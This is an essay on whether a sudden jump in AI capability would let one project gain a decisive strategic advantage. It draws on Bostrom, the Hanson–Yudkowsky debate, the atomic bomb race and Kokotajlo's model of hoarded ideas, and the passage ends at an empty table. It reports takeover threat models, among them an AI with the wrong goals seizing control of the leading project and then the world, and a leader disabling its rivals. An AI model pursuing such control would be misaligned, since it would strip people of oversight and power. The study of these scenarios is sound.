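# Whether discontinuous AI progress implies a single project pulling ahead

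## The argument from a sudden jump to a single leader

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Much of the writing about how this competition will end assumes that if AI capability jumps suddenly, the developer that makes the jump will end up far ahead of the others, perhaps far enough to dictate terms to everyone. If so, the character and competence of one organisation could determine the outcome, and every other organisation has a reason to race. Otherwise, several developers would go through the jump at almost the same time, and the main concern would be rivalry between near-equals.

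The best-known statement of the argument is chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom asks whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let it take control of the world. A project here is an organisation or closely coordinated group that develops frontier AI, the most capable AI that exists at the time. The opportunity would come during takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Takeoff might be quick because of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each round speeds up the next.

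An older version of the argument comes from a debate on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of self-improving AI, thought that a single system could outgrow the rest of the world. Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent nine years in AI research, thought this very unlikely. In *Test Near, Apply Far*, his contribution to the debate, Hanson (2008) asked people to test a new theory on nearby cases, where there is evidence, before trusting it about remote ones. There were few nearby cases in AI in 2008, but there are more now, because the dates when the leader and its rivals reached several advances since 2024 are known.

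The claim that a jump is enough to put a single project ahead is easy to confuse with its converse, that a project can get that far ahead only by a jump. A person can accept either claim and reject the other.

### How to size a jump

The usual measure of a discontinuity comes from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly everything people can) defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from past progress. Its size is the number of years that progress at the old rate would have needed to produce the same gain. In the group's example, chess programs on the SSDF list, a Swedish record of their strength, made a bit over five years of progress at once in 2007.

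Jumps of more than about ten years of progress seem to be rare on measures that people care about. AI Impacts had verified around five of them and knew of several other likely cases. The count excludes first appearances because they can be infinitely large jumps on measures nobody cares about, as when the first scooter of a given make takes the number of such scooters from zero to one.

Using this measure takes some judgement, because someone has to decide how to extend the old trend. The size of the jump also depends on how fast the field was already moving. If a new method makes systems eight times better on some scale, that is three doublings, which amounts to a jump of eighteen months in a field that doubles every six months and six years in a field that doubles every two years. The choice of time step matters too, since progress that looks even when plotted by year may look like a series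 of separate jumps when plotted by month.

The definition compares a record only with its own past, and the record rises by the same amount whether one laboratory has the new method or fifty do.

### Capability gap and time lead

Measuring who is ahead, and by how much, requires two further quantities. The capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are than a rival's at one moment. The time lead is how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current level. People often confuse the two ("two years ahead" can mean either), but after a jump the capability gap can be large even if the time lead is short.

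*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of an AI race between two countries, distinguishes the gap from the catch-up time. The gap is the leader's capability minus the follower's. The catch-up time is the number of months for which the leader could stop all work and still be in front. The link between them is diffusion, the spread of ideas, methods or systems from one project to another through publication, staff who change employers, imitation of products, or theft. In the model, diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap every month. If that share were 10 per cent (a figure for illustration), the leader stood still and the follower did no research of its own, the gap would halve in about seven months, whatever its initial size.

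Progress can be sudden and shared. If a chipmaker started selling a processor that cut the cost of training AI tenfold, and every project received it in the same month, AI capability would jump sharply without any project gaining on the others. Hanson expects something related, though it involves speed more than suddenness. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, which catalogues what different writers mean by "takeoff", explains that he thinks the world economy might come to double within months, contrary to the common impression that he predicts slow change. He rejects the view that growth will be extremely uneven between projects.

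One project can also pull ahead through smooth progress. If two projects start level, and one steadily doubles its capability every year while the other does so every eighteen months, then after six years the leader will have doubled six times and the follower four. The leader will be four times as capable, and the follower will need three more years to reach the level the leader has reached by then. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, lists steadily faster growth among the ways a large gap could open, along with an abrupt jump and progress so fast that it might as well be one. She adds that such growth is itself a bit like a jump, since presumably something valuable changed when it began.

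### Bostrom's timing argument

Bostrom compares how long a takeoff lasts (T) with how far apart competing projects usually are (L). The leader starts its takeoff at month zero and finishes at month T, while the runner-up starts at month L. If T is smaller than L, the leader finishes before the runner-up starts. If a takeoff lasts one month and the projects are twenty months apart, the leader would finish nineteen months before the runner-up started and would have the only finished system for twenty months.

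The argument then depends on realistic values for L, which Bostrom looks for in the strategic technology races of the Cold War. His table gives the year each of ten countries acquired each of six technologies. The United States and the Soviet Union were the first two countries to acquire each technology.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Bostrom's lag, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 |
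| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile, deployed | 1959 | 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 60 |

The row for the fusion bomb lists 1952 and 1953 but gives a lag of 36 months. A note in the book explains that the Soviet test of 1953 was the first to involve fusion reactions, but Bostrom measures the lag to a 1955 test, the first in which fusion supplied most of the power. If the 1953 device counts, the lag drops to about nine months. For human spaceflight, a stricter comparison makes the lag longer. Alan Shepard's brief flight into space came one month after Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, but an American did not reach orbit until February 1962, ten months after Gagarin. Bostrom grants that such gaps are somewhat arbitrary, because they depend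 on which capabilities one treats as equivalent.

Even so, half of the lags are under five months and half are three years or longer, so Bostrom's typical lag of "a few months to a few years" describes the range better than it describes any one race. The range is enough for his argument. A fast takeoff, lasting hours, days or weeks, would be shorter than almost all of these lags, so he concludes that two projects are very unlikely to go through one at the same time. If takeoff lasts years or decades, several projects probably would go through it together. He thinks a takeoff of intermediate length could go either way.

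Missiles and bombs are imperfect analogies for AI. They were state programmes that needed factories, test ranges and rare materials, so a spy who stole the plans for an atomic bomb still had to get one built. An AI system is software, and Bostrom observes that a thief could carry one off on a portable drive, which would make lags much shorter than those in the table. He also considers mathematical discoveries, which need no factories. Two central ideas of modern cryptography, the Diffie–Hellman key exchange and the RSA scheme, reached the academic literature in 1976 and 1978. British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s, though this became public only much later. The ideas therefore stayed secret for some years before outsiders found them independently.

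The lags in the table are all observed, so they already include the effects of any spying, imitation and encouragement that took place. Bostrom says that many of the laggards benefited from espionage and public information, and that merely showing that something is possible can prompt others to work on it. L is therefore a replication time, the interval between one project gaining a capability and another gaining it by any route. It depends partly on the leader, who shortens it by publishing, selling or boasting.

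### The premises

A sudden jump implies a single dominant project only if the following are also true.

1. One project gets the jump first, instead of several getting it together.
2. Replication is slow.
3. The leader can turn its capability gap into something lasting before its rivals reproduce the jump.

Hanson, who rejects the conclusion, gives nearly the same list. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage from his book *The Age of Em* in which he says that believers in a local explosion must assume that a very powerful set of innovations in AI design remains undiscovered, and that one team will find that set first and keep it secret for long enough. The size of the jump does not establish that the secret would last that long.

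A sudden jump can create a large capability gap but only a short time lead. Suppose two projects are level, and both follow the old trend of one year's progress per year. One then makes a jump worth three years of progress, and the other copies it six months later. On the day of the jump, the capability gap is three years of progress, which is large by historical standards. The time lead is six months, because that is how long the other project will take to reach the leader's present level. Over those six months, the capability gap stays at three years while the time lead shrinks to zero, and then the gap closes all at once.

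In this simple setting, the time lead equals the replication time or the size of the jump, whichever is smaller. If the jump had been worth thirty years of progress and copying it had still taken six months, the lead would still have been six months. The lead would also have been six months if the jump had been impossible to copy but worth only six months of progress, because rivals would have covered the distance through their ordinary work in that time. For large jumps, the replication time therefore sets the lead.

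The setting leaves out a possible advantage for the leader, since better AI may speed up the leader's own research. Suppose the jump triples the pace of research for whoever has it. In six months the leader then gains eighteen months of progress at the old pace, on top of its three-year lead, while its rivals gain six. When the rivals copy the original jump, they are still one year of progress behind, a third of the original gap, and at their new, tripled pace they need four months to cover it. Whether the lead grows from there depends on whether the rivals can copy the later advances as well.

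Bostrom suggests that copying may also get harder as the gap widens, whereas the fixed-share assumption in *Agreements Have a Clock* implies that the flow of knowledge to the follower grows in proportion to the gap. He compares the follower to a cyclist who shelters from the wind behind other riders and loses that shelter if he drops too far back. A project that lags badly may lack the understanding or equipment to use the leader's discoveries. A leader that is far enough ahead may also be able to plug its leaks or sabotage its competitors. If Bostrom is right, a large enough jump takes longer to copy, and the simple arithmetic understates the leader's advantage. Nobody has shown how large the gap must be for this to happen, or that any AI developer has come near it.

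*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for the opposite tendency. Pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up to it, since followers can use the leader's own models, for example through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. And if nobody can stop well-resourced governments from stealing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), a huge advantage in capability is unlikely, provided the thief has the skill to run the model and improve on it. One might add that the thief also needs computers to run the model on, and stealing the model doesn't close any gap in hardware.

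In a contribution to Grace's notes, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is sceptical that a leading project could use its lead to outcompete the rest of the world. He points out that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. He argues that a small group with a better technology will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology outweighs the difference in size. The group will also ordinarily sell or lease the technology, because it is worth more the more widely people use it. Christiano estimates that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

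For a project with a billion dollars to spend, a ten-thousandfold rise would give ten trillion, which Christiano calls a modest fraction of world output. A thousandfold rise would give one trillion, less than the world spends on its armed forces. But the required rise shrinks in proportion to the project's budget, so a project with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold rise to reach ten trillion. Reaching that scale sounds nearly impossible for a small team, but it is much less unlikely for a very large company or a state.

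A reader of Grace's notes objected that Christiano's standard was too demanding, since a project seeking control needs to overpower only a carefully chosen part of the world, such as its armies, and could steal resources instead of earning them. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that governments were more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets than to let it steal theirs. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but he doubts that such changes will happen.

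Grace also objects that AI could come to outweigh all other human effort combined without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different parties might control different copies of it. A company that sells its system to thousands of customers spreads the capability without giving away the method. It may be far ahead of its rivals technically and still have no lead over the world's other institutions, because they can use the same system.

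Political arguments tend to assume that a lead in AI will last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this the durable lead assumption and finds it throughout current policy debate. Proponents argue that frontier models need data centres costing billions of dollars, and that early leaders will capture investment that competitors struggle to match. The paper objects that this reasoning assumes a temporary advantage in speed will become permanent, whereas efficiency gains keep letting competitors reach frontier capability with far fewer resources. *Against racing to AGI* makes the narrower point that a very advanced system might give a decisive advantage over competitors who have only today's AI, but not over those who are slightly behind.

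### Do improvements stay where they are made?

Hanson came to see his main disagreement with Yudkowsky in 2008 as being about what he called locality, or whether an improvement found by one system would spread to the others.

Yudkowsky thought AI projects would mostly not trade their advances with each other. His post *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* starts from the AI of its day, when every program had its own internal design and no one could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it in. Two systems that each form their own concept of an apple will represent it differently, which makes sharing knowledge difficult even when both run the same code. He expected almost no direct trade in learned knowledge between systems with different designs, and he thought the same barrier would block trade in improvements to their code. Improvements, and the further gains built on them, would therefore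 stay with the project that made them. He allowed that a major general-purpose algorithm might be worth selling, but noted that only a few algorithms are ever widely used.

Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had generalised from an immature field. He argued that nearly every new technology begins in a wide variety of forms, then converges as people find out what works and as the benefits of compatibility lock in popular designs. Developers who start from scratch alone seldom beat groups whose common standards let them share improvements. Hanson also distinguished a system's architecture, the few features that are most important and least modular, from its content, the many small modular ones. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, and most developers follow common standards, the whole AI sector might grow very fast without any one project pulling ahead.

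Hanson thinks a single project could pull far ahead only if there were many deep insights about architecture in close succession. Twenty insights that each made a system twice as effective would make it about a million times as powerful, and he thought even that nowhere near enough for a small team to overtake the world. Years later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he listed examples of big, lumpy innovations among the things he would like to see more work on. He has never denied that such innovations occur, and he accepts nuclear weapons as an example, but he denies that they usually account for much of the value in innovation.

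On sharing, Yudkowsky answered that systems able to understand one another's algorithms well enough to trade improvements would already be capable of doing AI theory, and he thought the takeoff would have started by then. He has since argued that sharing keeps the country with the most knowledge from pulling further and further ahead of the next, because improvements made in one country soon reach others. He claims that when an AI improves itself from the inside, its improvements would not spread this way.

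Hanson has been closer to right about standards so far. Most leading language models today are variants of one architecture, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Yudkowsky's barrier was also to AI systems exchanging their internal contents directly, which rival laboratories have not needed. Their engineers can adopt an idea once they understand it, or train a model on another model's outputs. But developers do not share all their progress, even though they use a common design. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, which rose by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period it covers. Algorithmic improvements shared by all developers made training 7.5 times as efficient. Techniques particular to one developer left differences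 of up to 61 times in the compute that different developers needed for the same capability.

The 61-fold difference gives some support to Yudkowsky's side. It is an extreme value, not a typical one, but it is much larger than the shared gain, and the paper concludes that diffusion may be slower than people often assume. The paper also concludes that no developer is likely to stay in front without access to rapidly growing compute. The argument from a sudden jump would then overstate how much a secret method is worth to a project that cannot keep buying hardware.

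*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) examines whether developers of large language models catch up with the frontier. It finds that they improve most in the categories where they had lagged it (a coefficient of 0.48, with a standard error of about 0.12), and that performance gaps have narrowed. Developers gained more where they were themselves weak than where a rival was unusually strong, and the same pattern would appear if weak areas were simply the easiest to improve, so the result does not prove copying. Whether developers copied makes little difference to the length of a lead, because replication time counts a capability as reproduced regardless of how the rival achieved it.

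### Whether a decisive advantage needs a jump

AI Impacts' report lists "a party gaining decisive strategic advantage" among the possible results of a discontinuity, and adds the converse claim that such an advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity. AI Impacts concludes that how much to plan for this outcome depends on how likely a discontinuity is. It finds that large jumps are rare across technology and has seen no convincing argument that AI is an exception. If the converse claim is right, a single all-powerful project is therefore improbable too.

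The natural case for this inference is that, without a jump, someone is always a little behind the leader with systems only a little worse, so it is hard to see how anyone could overpower the world. Christiano reasons roughly this way when he says that, without rapid changes, he sees little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

The argument's weak point is the phrase "a little worse", because the capability gap can become large even on a smooth path. The gap is roughly the time lead multiplied by the pace of progress. If the pace gradually rises tenfold for everyone, the gap from a six-month lead grows from half a year of progress at the old pace to five years. The leader's systems go from slightly better to much better, even though it has made no jump and its time lead is still six months.

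Bostrom describes a scenario in which a takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts it six months before the runner-up. Each project takes nine months to reach what he calls the crossover, the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than its makers and the rest of the world together. Three months of explosive growth then carry it to strong superintelligence. The leader gets there at month twelve, while the runner-up does not reach its own crossover until month fifteen. Bostrom thinks these three months would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and the opportunity to disable its competitors, even though the takeoff is not fast by his definition and the projects stay six months apart throughout.

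Grace remarked that before the crossover, most of a system's improvement comes from outside it, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar speed. This counts against Bostrom's scenario, because a runner-up drawing on the same outside progress might not stay six months behind for nine months. His scenario requires that the runner-up fail to catch up during the slow stretch, when borrowing should be easiest, and that the leader then need only three months to make its position permanent. These are again assumptions about replication and about the use of a lead, and the argument needs them on a smooth path just as it does after a jump. Grace thinks that somebody could take over the world without a step change in anything, but that it is less likely. Daniel Kokotajlo later built a model in which a leader that hoards its ideas does so through smooth progress alone.

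## The first atomic bomb and its four-year lead

Of all strategic technologies, the atomic bomb best fits the argument that a sudden jump lets one project pull ahead. One project made an enormous advance in secret, and rival governments grasped its importance within days of its first use. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, dates the American monopoly from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, a little over 49 months.

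### How large the jump was

In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. By 1945 the best one was 4,500 times as powerful, according to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. In *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, AI Impacts fitted an exponential trend to the TNT equivalent per kilogram of explosives from gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene, the strongest explosive before the bomb. At that rate, progress would have taken about 7,000 years to reach the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

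Going from 2 to 4,500 takes roughly eleven doublings, so the old trend amounts to one doubling about every six centuries. With a trend that slow, even a modest advance would look like centuries of progress. A linear trend, or an exponential one that leaves out the early gunpowder figure, still gives more than 3,000 years.

The jump is much less clear in cost. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton around 1920. An early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if the full cost of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, is spread over the first nine bombs. These figures are rough, and they favour the older explosives because they count only the explosive material for TNT but the complete weapon for the atomic bomb. AI Impacts concludes that it is unclear whether the first bombs improved explosive power per dollar at all. *The abruptness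 of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950, when the United States had more than a hundred bombs, killing people with them cost about a tenth as much as with conventional firebombing. Much of the improvement in cost therefore came over several years, after the jump in power.

### Why the United States was first

The basic idea was public. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and published it almost immediately. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) recounts how three physicists then realised independently, within about a week, that fission might sustain a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, who had thought of chain reactions in 1933, persuaded one of them, Enrico Fermi, to keep quiet, but failed to persuade Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, which published in *Nature* in spring 1939. The United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet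 Union and Japan all started programmes.

The United States was slow at first. For three years a badly run committee oversaw its effort, and the committee's head filed away a British report on how to make a bomb instead of showing it to his scientists. Once the government committed itself in 1942, it spent more than a hundred times as much in three years as it had in the previous three. The project cost $1.83 billion in total and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Around 60 per cent of the money went to Oak Ridge, which separated the rare type of uranium a bomb needs from the common type. Only about 8 per cent paid for scientific work. The United States could afford to try several separation methods and two bomb designs at once, so it did not have to guess which would work.

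The American project's competitors had less money, less material or a war on their own soil. German physicists rejected graphite for their reactors after measuring it wrongly, so they depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a CIA history by Lowenhaupt, says that despite "paltry official backing" they were only just short of a self-sustaining reaction when the war in Europe ended. Britain led on theory for a time but then went into partnership with the Americans. Japan and the Soviet Union were short of uranium. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) reports that the Soviet Union had only 1.5 tons at the end of 1940. The German invasion in June 1941 halted most Soviet work, and the programme had about 20 scientists when it restarted in earnest in 1943.

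One project did build the bomb first, as the argument requires. But it did so mainly because of industrial capacity and political will, and its rivals already knew the idea that had started the race.

### How the Soviet Union caught up

Soviet spies reported on the Allied work from early on. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of the report the Americans had filed away. In March 1943 Soviet scientists learned from espionage, probably by the physicist Klaus Fuchs, that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium, a second material for bombs. They had thought a reactor needed enriched uranium, so they had not expected to be able to build one. Fuchs moved to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team in 1944, and in October 1945 he handed over a detailed account of the implosion bomb, which uses conventional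 explosives to crush a ball of plutonium until it detonates.

David Greenglass, a machinist, and Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, also spied at Los Alamos. Historians identified a fourth spy there, the engineer Oscar Seborer, only decades later, as The Moscow Times reported in *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). In *Why spy?*, the historian of nuclear secrecy Alex Wellerstein (2015) notes that the project's security force tapped phones and opened mail but caught none of the spies at Los Alamos.

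For several years Soviet leaders made poor use of the intelligence they had. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of David Holloway's history of the Soviet programme, explains that the secret police chief Lavrentii Beria suspected it was a trick to draw the country into a ruinous waste of effort. The bombing of Hiroshima removed that doubt, and Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, "Ask for whatever you like."

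Ord considers the fact that an atomic bomb could work one of the most important secrets. Before August 1945, a government risked spending a fortune on a bomb and getting nothing, but afterwards it knew that enough effort would succeed. The United States could not use or even demonstrate its weapon without revealing this.

Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the project. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, had commissioned it because he expected scientists to talk once they went home, and he wanted a clear line between what they could and could not say. The report covered uranium separation, reactors and plutonium but left out implosion. Ord thinks it would have helped many countries greatly but the Soviet Union only a little, since Soviet scientists already knew most of it and used it mainly to check their spies'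 reports. They did gain from one blunder, when the second edition dropped a sentence that mentioned "poisoning", a build-up of by-products that can shut down a reactor. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and saw from the deletion that the problem was important.

Stolen knowledge was useful only to people who could understand it. According to Holloway, Soviet physicists had made much progress towards a chain reaction by 1941, which is why they could exploit the spies' reports. Kurchatov was not allowed to tell his colleagues about the spying, so he suggested promising ideas in seminars and let them do the research.

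Estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet Union range from one to three years. Ord gives one to two years as the usual figure. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom he cites, says two, mainly because Soviet scientists heard about plutonium in 1943 instead of 1945. Holloway reports that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies a saving of roughly two to three years. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can put a number on it, since the Soviet scientists repeated all the work. If these estimates are roughly right, perfect American secrecy would have extended the lead from four years to perhaps five to seven.

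The main bottleneck was material. Wellerstein says that producing the uranium or plutonium is most of the work of making a bomb, and that Soviet engineers had to figure out most of it themselves. By Gordin's account, Groves had cornered 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. Mellor says the shortage stalled the Soviet project after the war until ore arrived from Czechoslovakia and the Soviet zone of Germany. Kurchatov thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year, which matches the lower estimates of the time saved by all the spying. In 1950 the CIA estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb, and the programme drew heavily on prisoners from the labour camps.

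American forecasters mostly expected a longer lead. In November 1945 Groves told the Senate that a Soviet bomb would probably take 15 to 20 years if the work was completely secret. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. Gordin argues that Groves correctly identified what would slow the Soviet Union but did not allow for Stalin's ability to force an impoverished country to put the bomb first.

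Britain is an even clearer example of the gap between knowing how to build a bomb and building one. Its scientists had worked legally inside Los Alamos, yet it did not test a bomb until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. France followed in 1960 and China in 1964. These later projects had proof that a bomb could be built, a published outline and sometimes stolen drawings, but Gordin adds that no country has built its first bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, which took about three and a half years.

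The American lead was shorter for the next jump, the hydrogen bomb, than for the first atomic bomb, even counting from the American hydrogen bomb of 1952 to the full Soviet one of 1955. Holloway credits the Soviet hydrogen bomb to independent work, although Fuchs had passed on some American research on it.

### Whether the monopoly was decisive

The US monopoly on the bomb was of limited value because the country had very few bombs for most of that period. According to the US Department of Energy, the stockpile was 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Military planners thought it would take about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). The United States did not pass that number until 1951, after its monopoly had ended.

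The bombs were also hard to use. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Atomic Air* (2012) says President Truman was visibly shocked in April 1947 when officials told him that none of the bombs was assembled and that few people knew how to assemble one. Only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry them. In a 1946 test in the Pacific, a crew missed the target battleship by nearly half a mile, despite months of practice and perfect weather. Delivery later improved, and Weapons and Warfare counts more than 120 suitable aircraft by January 1949.

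In May 1949, three months before the Soviet test, a committee of senior officers told the Joint Chiefs of Staff what an all-out atomic attack would achieve. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) assumed that every planned bomb would reach its target in 70 Soviet cities. The officers expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30 to 40 per cent of industrial capacity. They did not expect surrender, and they thought Soviet armies could still advance quickly into Western Europe, though fuel and supplies would then start to run short. They still wanted the bomb for any such war and thought the advantages of using it early would be "transcending". This is a very large military advantage, but it falls well short of what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

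The stockpile may have been small because the United States had demobilised and had no plan to exploit its monopoly. The mathematician John von Neumann did want to exploit it. According to a discussion of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, he urged a nuclear strike on Moscow before the Soviet Union could build an arsenal. The rise from 13 bombs to 170 in two years suggests that a government set on conquest could have had many more by 1947. But Groves was struggling to keep production going, and for a time technical faults threatened to close at least part of the plutonium works. It is therefore hard to say whether a more ruthless government could have made the lead decisive.

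Soviet spying weakened the American position well before it helped to produce a Soviet bomb. Stalin knew from the spy Klaus Fuchs how few atomic weapons the United States had. Carnegie Quarterly describes how Soviet negotiators took a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe to show that the bomb did not frighten them, while Washington never devised a clear strategy for extracting concessions. The Soviet test in 1949 ended the American monopoly, but the United States still had far more weapons. Its stockpile reached 299 in 1950, when the Soviet Union did not yet have a significant atomic force.

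### What the case says about AI

People who expect long leads can point out that the Manhattan Project stayed four years ahead despite being infiltrated by many spies. Kokotajlo (2019) uses the example this way in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. Sceptics can reply that an advance equivalent to 7,000 years of progress produced a lead of only 49 months, because the lead depended on how long it took to find uranium and build reactors.

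Both readings are fair, but neither applies to software without changes. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough, and he infers that even an AI project as secure as Los Alamos would have rivals close behind. A rival that learned the key ideas behind the bomb early still faced years of construction. Copying software takes no production facilities, as AI Impacts notes, so for AI the nearest equivalent to uranium is chips and data centres. A rival that already has plenty of them could catch up much faster than the Soviet Union did.

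The same ease of copying would help the leader, though. Two years after Hiroshima, the United States had 13 bombs. An AI developer could run as many copies of a new system as its computers allowed as soon as it was finished. It might therefore do more with a six-month lead than the United States did with four years. Those copies might also help build the next system, whereas having an atomic bomb did not speed up physicists' work.

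## Kokotajlo's model of hoarded ideas

The atomic bomb was an enormous jump that gave one country a lead. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a project could gain a decisive lead without any jump. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI overtaking people. His argument started from a slogan he had heard from Christiano, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. On this view, progress is continuous and many projects share in it. People who held the view usually concluded that no project would get far ahead, because slightly weaker rivals could combine against the front-runner.

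Kokotajlo accepted the slogan but rejected the conclusion. He gave at least a 30 per cent chance that, even in such a future, one project or one AI would at some point be able to take over the world if it chose to. He did not particularly expect a group of people to take over. He was more worried that an AI with the wrong goals would take control of the leading project and then of everything else.

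### A thirty-year lead at a faster pace

Kokotajlo begins his argument with history, comparing countries by Elo rating, the chess ranking system in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90 per cent of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and fighter aircraft would have easily defeated those of 30 years earlier. No great power ever had such a lead over the others, so they kept one another in check. He concludes that a power with such a lead could have taken over the world.

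Kokotajlo admits he is no historian, and commenters on the post disputed his example. One argued that Germany's army of 1939 would have run out of fuel, because the world of 1910 could not have supplied it. The same commenter pointed to Afghanistan, which the United States invaded with overwhelming technical superiority but where it still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have overrun western Europe before its economy failed, but he had no clear answer on Afghanistan.

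He then rescales the thirty years for faster progress. At ten times the speed, three years bring as much change as thirty did, and at a hundred times, 0.3 years do. A lead of between four months and three years should therefore be enough. Kokotajlo thinks leads of this length are fairly common among technology projects, though he had little data. In *How common is it for one entity to have a 3+ year technological lead on its nearest competitor?* (November 2019), he was still asking readers for examples at the long end of the range.

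The lead also has to last for the few years that matter. Kokotajlo argues that leaks and successful spying will become only a little more frequent while research speeds up 10 to 100 times, because the people and institutions involved will still be human. England tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but it had to guard a whole economy for decades, while an AI company would have to guard one organisation for a few years.

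A project that keeps its innovations secret gives up income from them. Kokotajlo thought that investors, a parent company or a government could support such a project for about five years. At the time, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had never made a profit and was losing around a billion dollars a year. Commenters doubted that this kind of support could continue in an economic boom. They argued that if the economy grows many times faster than today, a rich backer will be comparatively poor three years later unless it has shared in the growth, and a project that sells nothing will fall behind in buying computers. Kokotajlo came to think this was a good point about companies, but added that a government could tax the boom to fund a secret project. A company might also sell the use of its system without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

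### How hoarding builds a lead

Kokotajlo built a toy model to show that a project could overpower the rest of the world without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which sceptics had told him was impossible. In the model, a project that discovers an idea can either publish it or hoard it. Each project can use all the published ideas plus its own hoard.

Suppose 1,000 ideas are public, the leader has hoarded 100 and each of ten rivals has hoarded 60. The rivals have 600 secrets between them, six times as many as the leader. But they keep their secrets from one another, so each can use only 1,060 ideas while the leader can use 1,100. If the leader adds ten secrets a year and each rival adds six, the gap of 40 ideas grows by four every year, even though the rivals together discover far more.

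Kokotajlo then assumes that a project finds new ideas at a rate proportional to the number it can already use. The leader has more ideas, so it finds new ones more quickly, and the gap grows even faster.

The rivals could respond by pooling their hoards. In the example, any two of them would have 120 secrets between them, enough to overtake the leader. Kokotajlo answers that coalitions to share AI research will be hard to form, because such research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would just be another project, and could gain a decisive advantage itself. That is fair if a few people control the coalition, but a group of a dozen firms and their governments is very different from the single developer that people usually worry about. When commenters pressed him, he said he expected two or three coalitions of almost equal strength, which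 sounds like a stand-off.

In his own scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early on. They keep reading everyone else's research but stop publishing their own, and the front-runner is a year ahead of the runner-up. Spying, sales and leaks then cut the lead to six months. Kokotajlo says by this time six months will be like 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. At the speed-ups he started with, six months would be like 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times faster than in the industrial era for a six-month lead to equal the thirty years his argument requires.

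### The mistake about time

Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in January 2021. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Many commenters had attacked the claim that a lead would last, but as far as he could tell, none had spotted this mistake.

Suppose two projects hoard every idea they find. Each doubles its stock every year, and one is a year ahead of the other.

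| Years from now | Leader's ideas | Rival's ideas | Gap in ideas | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
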